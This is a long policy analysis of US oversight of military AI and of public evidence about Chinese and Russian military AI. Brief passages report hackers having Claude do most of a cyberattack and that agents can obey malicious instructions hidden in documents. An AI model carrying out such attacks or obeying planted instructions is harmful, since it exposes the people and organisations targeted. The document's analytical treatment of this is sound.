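Testing a model before deployment is the earliest of several checks that can stop a faulty output from leading to a strike. Later, officials authorise the system's use, lawyers and commanders examine each attack, and investigators and legislators can review the records. Those final reviewers know the most about a mistake, but by then it may have killed someone. In the United States, the strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons and do not cover most uses of language models.

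### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

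Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets can require a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

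Some weapons need no senior review. They include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against objects such as incoming missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. A tool that ranks targets is harder to classify. The Pentagon could treat it as separate software, which the directive would not cover. It could also treat the tool as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition of such weapons expressly includes software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks selected targets.

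| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks ships by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Target-ranking tool, treated as part of a weapon | Yes, including testing and legal review | No, if an operator selects each target |
| Target-ranking tool, treated as separate software | No | No |
| Chatbot that drafts intelligence reports | No | No |

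Even if the Pentagon accepted General Donahue's description of Maven as a weapons system, the directive would not require a senior official to approve it while operators still chose the targets. Maven would have to meet the directive's testing standards, though, which is a good reason to settle whether it is a weapons system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that runs the targeting cycle as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update to the definitions. A drawback of a broad definition is that staff might need to run new tests for every change to a shared map.

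The directive binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

### Testing before fielding

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Developers must also test later changes. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves them to decide what is acceptable.

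The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who does not answer to the teams building the weapons, sets the standards and judges whether the systems the office oversees have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The office kept all its duties under the directive, and AI adds to them because developers update software far more often than they redesign a missile.

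Some testing may move closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for a new autonomous warfare command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Troops who will use a drone may design more realistic tests than a distant office would. But a commander who has promised to deploy the drone by a certain date has a reason to accept a poor result, so an independent office still needs enough staff to check the data.

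For AI more broadly, Trump's memorandum ordered officials to submit standard testing methods for national security systems within 120 days, by 3 October. The White House reviews the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

### Authorising a use

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must comply with these principles to be approved. A 2021 memo added six "tenets" of responsible AI for the whole department, including oversight and real-time monitoring.

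The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well this works in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

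Ten projects are too few for a reliable estimate of the total. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Some projects were also at an early stage. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the 2021 document was ultimately a memo.

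Hegseth has meanwhile made some approvals faster. In a 28 September memo on weapons against drones, he called for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information and barred repeated safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That is sensible for a base under drone attack, where waiting can get people killed, but it would be harder to justify for a target-ranking tool, whose mistakes mostly harm people other than its users.

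Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads Trump's memorandum as a sign of caution, while EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its text supports both readings. The memorandum orders new rules for testing and governance, but it also orders faster adoption and requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the military from using an AI system it depends on. This last requirement leaves less room for suppliers' usage restrictions and makes the government's own checks more important.

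### Legal duties when approving an attack

The law of war imposes three duties on a commander who approves an attack. **Distinction** means attacking only combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. **Precaution** means doing what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. The best-known wording is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three duties.

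In the hypothetical case of the truck in the warehouse yard, distinction requires the commander to decide whether the truck really is a launcher, as the software labelled it. Proportionality requires estimating how many people are in the warehouse and judging whether destroying one launcher justifies the danger to them. Precaution might mean sending another drone, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting for the truck to leave town. A program can help with the estimates, but no formula defines when the danger to people in the warehouse is excessive.

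A commander may rely on a machine's recommendation, just as on a report from a person. The legality of the decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what investigators discover later. So the commander needs to know roughly how reliable the software is in the current conditions. If soldiers have found that its detections get worse in snow, approving a strike in snow without looking at the video would be hard to defend.

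What is feasible also depends on the time available. Livingstone reports that Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dated the wall separating the Minab school from the naval base to between 2013 and 2016, so the change was at least nine years old. Checking a recent image of a fixed site on a prepared list takes far less time than that, so the pace of the campaign does little to excuse the failure.

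Military lawyers advise on these decisions, but they usually start from the target file. If the file lists a school as a "military facility", a lawyer can judge whether attacking such a facility would be lawful without noticing the mistake.

The Pentagon says commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. Drinkall describes the worry that this may not work in practice, because sharing a decision between people and AI can create a "responsibility gap". War crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness, so a commander who honestly trusted a false report may have committed no crime. The analyst and the software developer may not have either. Discipline and compensation can still follow, but only if the military investigates.

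### "Human in the loop" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Officials often promise a "human in the loop", which normally means the system cannot act until a person does something, such as approving a target. Directive 3000.09 instead requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up the ambiguity when it last revised the directive.

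Suppose a commander launches a drone with orders to attack any air-defence radar in an empty stretch of desert for the next 30 minutes. Nobody approves the individual attacks, so there is no human in the loop once the drone is flying. But the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target, and the Pentagon could consider that an appropriate level of judgment. The officer who told Manson how he clicked "Accept. Accept. Accept." was in the loop, yet he may have exercised less judgment than the commander who launched the drone.

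Neither phrase, therefore, guarantees careful review. "Human in the loop" is easier to check, because a log can show whether someone approved the strike. The directive's wording fits more situations, such as defending a ship against twenty missiles at once, but lets the Pentagon judge its own compliance. Many campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stronger standard that would also depend on how much the person knew and how much time they had.

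US doctrine already anticipates less human involvement. In April 2026 the military approved a revised targeting publication, which is unclassified but unreleased. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The publication envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement describes present practice, so it does not contradict the plan for the future, but it does not specify which decisions count as critical.

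### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. These are political statements without inspections to verify them, and they cover the final decision but not the analysis behind it, so a president could still personally order a launch because of a warning that a language model had written.

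The US pledge of 2022 was broader, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. The Biden administration repeated it in 2024 in a set of rules for AI in national security. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 still states that AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a nuclear order, which protects the launch more clearly than the advice given to the president.

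### Records and investigations

A good log would record which model produced an answer, which documents it used, who read the answer and when they approved the action. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires data sources that relevant staff can audit. Outsiders have much less information. Civilian agencies must publish annual lists of how they use AI, but the Pentagon is exempt.

Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", review it as rigorously as code written by people, and record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated changes that affect safety or security.

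A 2023 instruction on civilian harm governs the response when civilians die. It apparently remains in force, because the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001*, a memo from June 2026, still lists it as a reference. The April targeting doctrine also added material on reducing civilian harm. But Bloomberg's sources on Minab said the Pentagon had cut the teams that do much of this work, and written guidance cannot replace a specialist who would have noticed a football field there.

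### What Congress can require

Congress has mostly used annual defence acts to require information. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09's reviews. It also orders a team from across the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models. This method could eventually cover chatbots and target-ranking tools, which the directive's reviews do not cover.

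The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. Another section would authorise an autonomous systems command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. That section was only in the Senate's bill in October, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

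A law requiring human control would be harder to weaken than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered an update to the directive. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Reporting duties work only if the Pentagon complies. In September 2026 senators of both parties complained about a legally required briefing on defence strategy. "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report," said Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, according to Boston 25 News (*Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*). Another Republican who attended said the briefing had answered all his questions. Congress can withhold money when it is dissatisfied, but members first have to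 find out what the Pentagon has not told them. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon has also said little about which autonomous weapons have gone through senior review.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's rules cover more kinds of software than the American ones. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy of November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including decision support and office tools, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

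NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability. They apply to NATO's own use of AI and guide its members, but each country remains responsible for its forces' legal reviews and decisions. An officer using Maven at NATO headquarters may therefore work under both the alliance's principles and national law. A broad policy like Britain's at least makes someone responsible for assessing a chatbot before staff use it, though it would not ensure that anyone checks a particular answer.

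### Who had to check the AI-written intelligence report

The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo is a useful test of the American system because the chatbot's conclusion reached commanders as ordinary intelligence. The table shows which checks would have required someone to examine the conclusion.

| Check | Duty to examine the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | None | A chatbot is not a weapon |
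| Model testing and network approval | None | Both examine the tool, not each answer |
| Intelligence writing rules | Yes, before release | Analysts must separate evidence from judgment and consider alternatives |
| Legal advice on the boarding | Partial | Lawyers assess the grounds for suspicion, often from the report itself |
| Commander's approval | Partial | The commander must have good grounds but may rely on finished intelligence |
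| Logs, investigators and Congress | Only afterwards | They depend on someone discovering the error |

Only the intelligence organisation had a clear duty to check the claim against the manifest before the report circulated. The lawyers could also have asked for the evidence. In wartime, a navy may stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is liable to capture, for example because it carries contraband. A report of nuclear components would seem to provide those grounds, so a lawyer would have needed a particular reason to ask who or what had written it.

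The Pentagon's software rules are stricter on this point. If, after those rules took effect, the analyst had used a chatbot to write a script for sorting cargo manifests, someone would have had to review the script, and the project would have had to record which model wrote it. The Pentagon could apply both requirements to intelligence reports.

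## What is known when officials say an adversary is accelerating

When an official says a rival is speeding up its military AI, the intelligence behind the statement is usually secret. The public is then in a similar position to the commanders who received the report about the Chinese ship without the manifest that would have proved it false. Readers can still check how precise the official's claim is and compare it with the public evidence.

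The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, states in its executive summary that "China continues to accelerate its development of military technology" and lists AI among the examples. The summary does not specify which AI capability the Pentagon means, whom it compares China with, how it measured progress or over what period, all of which a reader would need to know to test the claim.

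"Accelerate" is also a stronger word than "grow". Suppose 10 Chinese brigades have target-recognition software in one year, 20 the next and 30 the year after. That is steady growth, but 10, 20 and 40 would be acceleration, so anyone who claims acceleration needs at least three measurements. China could also accelerate while falling further behind, if the American numbers for the same years were 10, 40 and 160.

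The one trend in the summary is that China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader. Over a little more than a decade, that is roughly 6 percent a year. The budget covers much more than AI, including salaries and submarines, and its near-doubling is as consistent with steady growth as with acceleration.

### A scale of evidence

Public evidence about a military technology ranges from what leaders say they want to what soldiers use in war. The table follows a hypothetical program that recognises warships in satellite images.

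| Kind of evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine or speech | An admiral says the navy must find aircraft carriers faster | Nobody may have started work |
| Research paper | A university reports 95 percent accuracy on public images | The images may be much clearer than real ones |
| Purchase notice | A naval unit invites bids for the program | No supplier may deliver it |
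| Prototype | A company shows it at a trade fair | It may work only in the demonstration |
| Exercise | A crew uses it to find ships in a drill | The crew may know roughly where the ships are |
| Fielding | Coastal missile units have it and train with it | Operators may distrust it and switch it off |
| Combat use | A unit uses it against an enemy that hides | It may find the wrong ships |

Purchase notices can show that an army wants a system very much, but even a thousand of them cannot show that any unit has it. Fielding a system does not prove that it works well either. US special operators in Somalia, for example, reportedly disconnected Maven's first algorithms.

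### China: plans, papers and purchases

China's ambitions for military AI are well documented. The core operational concept of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Communist Party, is to use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in US forces and strike them with units from every service. One of China's published goals for 2027 is to "accelerate" the military's adoption of AI. The Pentagon uses the same verb, but China's goal does not show how fast the PLA is actually adopting AI.

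The Pentagon is more cautious in the body of its report than in the summary. It writes that the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for AI-driven war and kept experimenting throughout 2024. The PLA is also slow to rewrite its doctrine. It issued one generation in 1999 and the next in 2020, and its leaders have complained that they cannot update it as they learn. Corruption is another obstacle. China removed its defence minister in 2023, probably over weapons purchases he had overseen in an earlier post.

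Some research papers describe military uses of AI. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Such work shows interest and skill, but military units may never use the systems a paper describes.

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco also wrote the study of Maven's users. In one request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to match intelligence from several sources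 by the target's location, which is also one of Maven's tasks. Many were for ways to detect US ships and submarines.

Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were trials, and that the PLA may have had low expectations for each one. They say the notices do not show whether any project produced something that worked. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the study.

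PLA contract awards are somewhat better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years, or about 1,400 a year. That is about four times the nearly 350 that CSET had counted for 2020, but the two counts are hard to compare. The earlier one covered equipment contracts and included purchases by state-owned defence companies. The later one covered only the PLA, and its definition included data collection and any hardware that "may" support AI. Some of the increase could come from the wider definition, and showing acceleration would take at least three counts.

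### China: prototypes and exercises

China has shown many prototypes. Its military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In 2026 it presented Atlas, a drone-swarm system, and Jiutian, a large aircraft that releases smaller drones. Displaying a vehicle in a parade proves that it exists but doesn't prove that its software can identify a target.

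The strongest public evidence comes from exercises. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* describes PLA drills held this year. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a summary by Syria's state news agency, SANA, lists AI that recognised targets and divided them among weapons, and decision-support systems for commanders. The summary does not report how often the software was right or how many units have it.

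The PLA has not fought a war for decades, so nobody, including the PLA, knows how its software would perform against an enemy who jams signals and sets out decoys. This lack of combat evidence does not prove that China is weak.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

An open-weight model is especially useful to an army because anyone can run it on an isolated network without asking its developer. On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on their investigation of such models from China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the report's military evidence.

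A notice of 10 July specified a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise hacking. In October 2024 the PLA had asked for models from another Chinese company, Zhipu, to run on an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

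These are purchase notices, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Within a day, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an article on a technology news site, made the stronger claim that the military was "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. The site discloses that it took the story from an agency and refined it with AI. Whether a person or a program changed the verb, a reader of this version would place the evidence two levels too high on the scale, at exercises instead of purchase notices.

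Purchase notices can also understate an army's use of AI. A unit that already has suitable computers can download DeepSeek for free without leaving a public record. The notices are therefore poor evidence that the PLA's use of these models is either widespread or limited.

### What Chinese specialists doubt

In a 2024 review for CSET, Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the wish-list study, examined dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and war. The defence experts who wrote them were far less confident than the official slogans suggested. They worried about scarce military data, weak sensors and networks, and systems whose outputs commanders could not trust. Some also feared that faster decisions by machines could escalate a conflict neither side wanted.

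According to SANA, the US commission found that Chinese researchers still describe the lack of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to uncrewed systems that must recognise objects. Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine might supply some of that data.

These doubts deserve to be taken seriously because the people raising them have little to gain from telling foreigners that China is behind. But they may be writing for Chinese budget officials, and a researcher who says the army lacks data may want a grant to collect it.

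The PLA also lacks confidence in its own officers' judgment, which is partly why it wants decision-support systems, as Probasco and colleagues explain. If that judgment really is weak, fewer officers will be able to spot the software's mistakes.

### Four claims compared with the public evidence

The Pentagon's claim is one of four prominent claims made in 2025 and 2026. The table shows the highest level of public evidence for each.

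| Who and when | Claim | Highest public evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, December 2025 | China "continues to accelerate" military AI | Exercises | Activity is well supported; acceleration is not shown |
| Admiral Paparo, April 2026 | The PLA already uses AI to boost its combat power | Exercises | Plausible, but fielding is not publicly confirmed |
| House committees, November 2026 | Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber skills | Tests of a commercial model | Partly supported for the model; does not measure the PLA |
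| Anthropic, November 2025 | Chinese state-backed hackers had Claude do most of the work in an attack | Operational use, from the company's own records | Strong on use; outsiders cannot confirm who did it |

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, believes the Chinese military is already using AI to increase its combat power. The quotation that follows begins more tentatively, with "I think they see AI's power from a targeting standpoint". Seeing AI's value in targeting is a matter of doctrine and doesn't establish that China has fielded such systems, as the reported view implies. Paparo reads classified intelligence and may well know of fielded systems, but the public can't verify his claim.

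General Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency was more careful that month. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said one of the PLA's priorities was to develop advanced combat capabilities faster, with AI among the key technologies. He also said Chinese leaders were still unsure whether their forces were ready to take Taiwan and counter a US intervention.

The House committees based their claim mainly on one model. In September 2026, an American AI developer, which the committees do not name in their foreword, reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer put the model at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By that evidence, the Chinese model was five months behind on this skill, hardly different from six. But anyone can now download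 a model at about this level, so the committees' word "safely" matters more than the number. The US standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That supports part of the claim but does not compare the model with the best closed ones.

Anthropic's claim is the only one of the four about a real operation. The company said that a group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them, and that it was highly confident the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check the attribution. The company had logs that nobody else could see and an interest in being known for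 detecting espionage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to measure than the gap between the two militaries. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score for each model. It then counts the months since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. At the beginning of 2026, Epoch estimated that this gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to 14.

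In 2025 the House Select Committee put the American lead at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In 2026 the same committee helped write a report that attacked the assumption of a six-month lead as outdated, though the committee's own 2025 estimate was already smaller. Both figures may be defensible, because the gap depends on which skill is measured and which models are compared.

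A gap measured in months can also mislead when the pace of progress changes. If the best American score rises by one point a month, a six-month gap is six points, but at two points a month it is 12. China could therefore stay six months behind while the gap in ability grew.

Even a perfect measure would reveal little about fielded military use, because armies adopt models much more slowly than laboratories release them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT Mil reached the Pentagon's portal 45 months later. If a PLA headquarters installed a model seven months behind the best one, but did so a year sooner than its American counterpart, it would have the better model in daily use. Probasco and colleagues likewise warn that leading in frontier models does not guarantee leading in deployment.

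Many military tasks do not need a frontier model. A much smaller vision model can find a destroyer in a satellite image. A hacker can also use a rival's model, as the group Anthropic caught apparently did.

Computing power may limit China more than the quality of its models. The Pentagon judged that China was still behind in the most advanced AI chips in 2024. Two years later, the US commission found that China had not overcome its main difficulties in making advanced processors, memory and chipmaking machines. The PLA has tried to buy American chips instead. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses notices that are evidence of this demand but do not establish how many chips the PLA received.

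For some dangers, the distance from the frontier hardly matters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, because they can already contribute to cyberattacks. Hackers who encrypt a hospital's records do the same harm whether or not a better American model exists. The Washington Times quotes a report on the same seven Chinese developers, apparently also by CNAS, which found that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The PLA would inherit this weakness, and a military agent could obey a command that an enemy had hidden in a document.

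Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot also released recent models with reduced offensive cyber abilities after the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of such technology. Public tests of these models may therefore underestimate what the companies can build. It is not known whether the PLA gets versions without these reductions.

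### Russia

Evidence about Russia is much more direct, because its weapons are in daily use and Ukrainians can take apart some of those that crash. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described an attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain and uses a small computer with an American Nvidia chip. The wreckage is good evidence of the drone's components and its use in combat, but it does not show how often the drone chooses targets correctly. Ukraine also has a reason to stress both the threat and the foreign parts.

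A combat test can show that a weapon is much less capable than its marketing suggests, as happened with an earlier Russian robot, the Uran-9. Russia promoted the remotely controlled armoured vehicle as a modern combat system and sent it to Syria. In 2018 Russian military researchers reported that it had repeatedly lost contact with its operators and had trouble firing on the move.

None of this involves frontier models. Russia seems to have made the most progress with small programs that help a drone fly and find a target when its radio link is jammed. Those skills don't automatically transfer to headquarters work like Maven's.

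### What China says about American military AI

Chinese officials make similar claims about the United States. China's 2019 defence white paper accused it of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology and new institutions. The accusation is no more precise than the Pentagon's sentence, since it mentions no specific capability, includes no measurement and treats an intention as a fact. According to the Defense Department, PLA writers are anxious about American competition and believe that Washington needs an external enemy to distract from problems at home. PLA writers cannot observe that motive, just as American analysts cannot observe Xi's.

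The evidence for American activity is nevertheless much stronger, because US forces have used Maven in several wars and officials discuss it publicly. They have also published enough figures to test for acceleration. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Officials gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September. The number of users therefore grew by roughly 30,000 in the first eight months or so, and by roughly 50,000 in the next eight.

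The best public evidence of acceleration in military AI concerns the United States, and no comparable series of user counts exists for any Chinese system. The U.S. figures are rounded, "user" may mean anything from an occasional visitor to a targeting officer, and having more users does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

American statements about intentions are hard for Chinese analysts to interpret. The Pentagon wrote in the preface to its report that it did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". Earlier the same year, President Trump had signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". An American reader might take the order's phrase to be about business, but a Chinese analyst has to plan for the less friendly reading.

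### The missile gap and the bomb that came early

The best-known false alarm about a rival's technology began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next four years, many American politicians and officers believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviets building far more of these missiles than the United States.

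| US intelligence estimate | Soviet missiles expected | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 at the latest | None in service by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About 4 in September 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate described what the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to build. In public debate, people treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build, much as they treated a request for DeepSeek as use of DeepSeek. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this reading by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only parts of the country, so a lack of missile bases in the pictures did not show whether the Soviets had built them elsewhere. Satellite photographs, which began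 to arrive in August 1960, eventually settled the question.

The Soviets built very few of their first intercontinental missiles, which were huge, took hours to prepare and needed enormous launch sites, and waited for a better design. American planners had not expected this. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, consistently gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but within weeks of his taking office, his defence secretary told reporters that it did not exist.

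Eight years earlier, American intelligence had made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA report dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave 1953 as the most likely date. Analysts had underestimated both Soviet access to uranium and the help that spies inside the American bomb project had provided.

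Estimates can also swing from too high to too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s that US predictions made in the 1960s, after the missile gap had embarrassed forecasters, usually understated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

### Why estimates go wrong

Secrecy can lead officials to underestimate or overestimate an adversary. It hid the Soviet bomb, and it also made it impossible to rule out hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Military AI is harder to observe than either, because satellite images can show how many launchers there are but not whether the command post beside them uses a good AI model, a bad one or none at all.

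Planners sensibly tend to prepare for the worst plausible case, because a commander who underestimates an enemy may lose a war. But it is misleading to repeat the worst case as the most likely one. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the PLA has fielded a system like Maven across its whole force, a 30 percent chance that a few headquarters have one, and a 60 percent chance that it is still running trials. A planner should prepare for the first possibility, but an official who tells Congress that China "has" such a system is describing something the analysts consider unlikely.

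Analysts can also wrongly assume that a rival will act as their own side would. In 1958 they assumed that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as they could, because the United States would have. Analysts today could make the same mistake by reading every Chinese request for decision support as a request for a Chinese Maven. Some of the requests do resemble Maven, which American officials mostly praise for its speed, but a military that distrusts its officers may want software that checks up on them or keeps decisions at the top.

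Finally, most of the people who make these claims have something to gain. Armed services want money, contractors want orders, and AI laboratories want rules that hold back their competitors. The House committees used their findings to argue for supporting American open-weight models, which would benefit American developers. Chinese companies also exaggerate when they show drone swarms to possible buyers. A claimant's interest is a reason to ask for the evidence, especially when the same organisation collects it, interprets it and asks for the budget, but it does not make the claim false. Officials can also be wrong without an obvious interest, as the CIA was about the Soviet bomb.

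In its next annual report, the Pentagon could make its claim about China much easier to check without revealing its sources. It could estimate how many PLA brigades trained regularly with AI target recognition in each of three consecutive years, giving a range for each figure and saying how confident it is. If those figures are secret, it could at least say whether the evidence came from purchases, exercises or fielded units.

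## How a belief about a rival can drive an arms race

Scharre (2021) writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides suffered from the new weapon, and neither gained a significant advantage. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries that fear of a rival's AI could have a similar result.

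Mathematical models help explain how a belief about a rival can drive an arms race. A century-old model describes how many weapons each side buys, and a newer one describes how careful each side is.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the research that followed. Richardson's equations describe how two hostile countries, A and B, change their stocks of arms:

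dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

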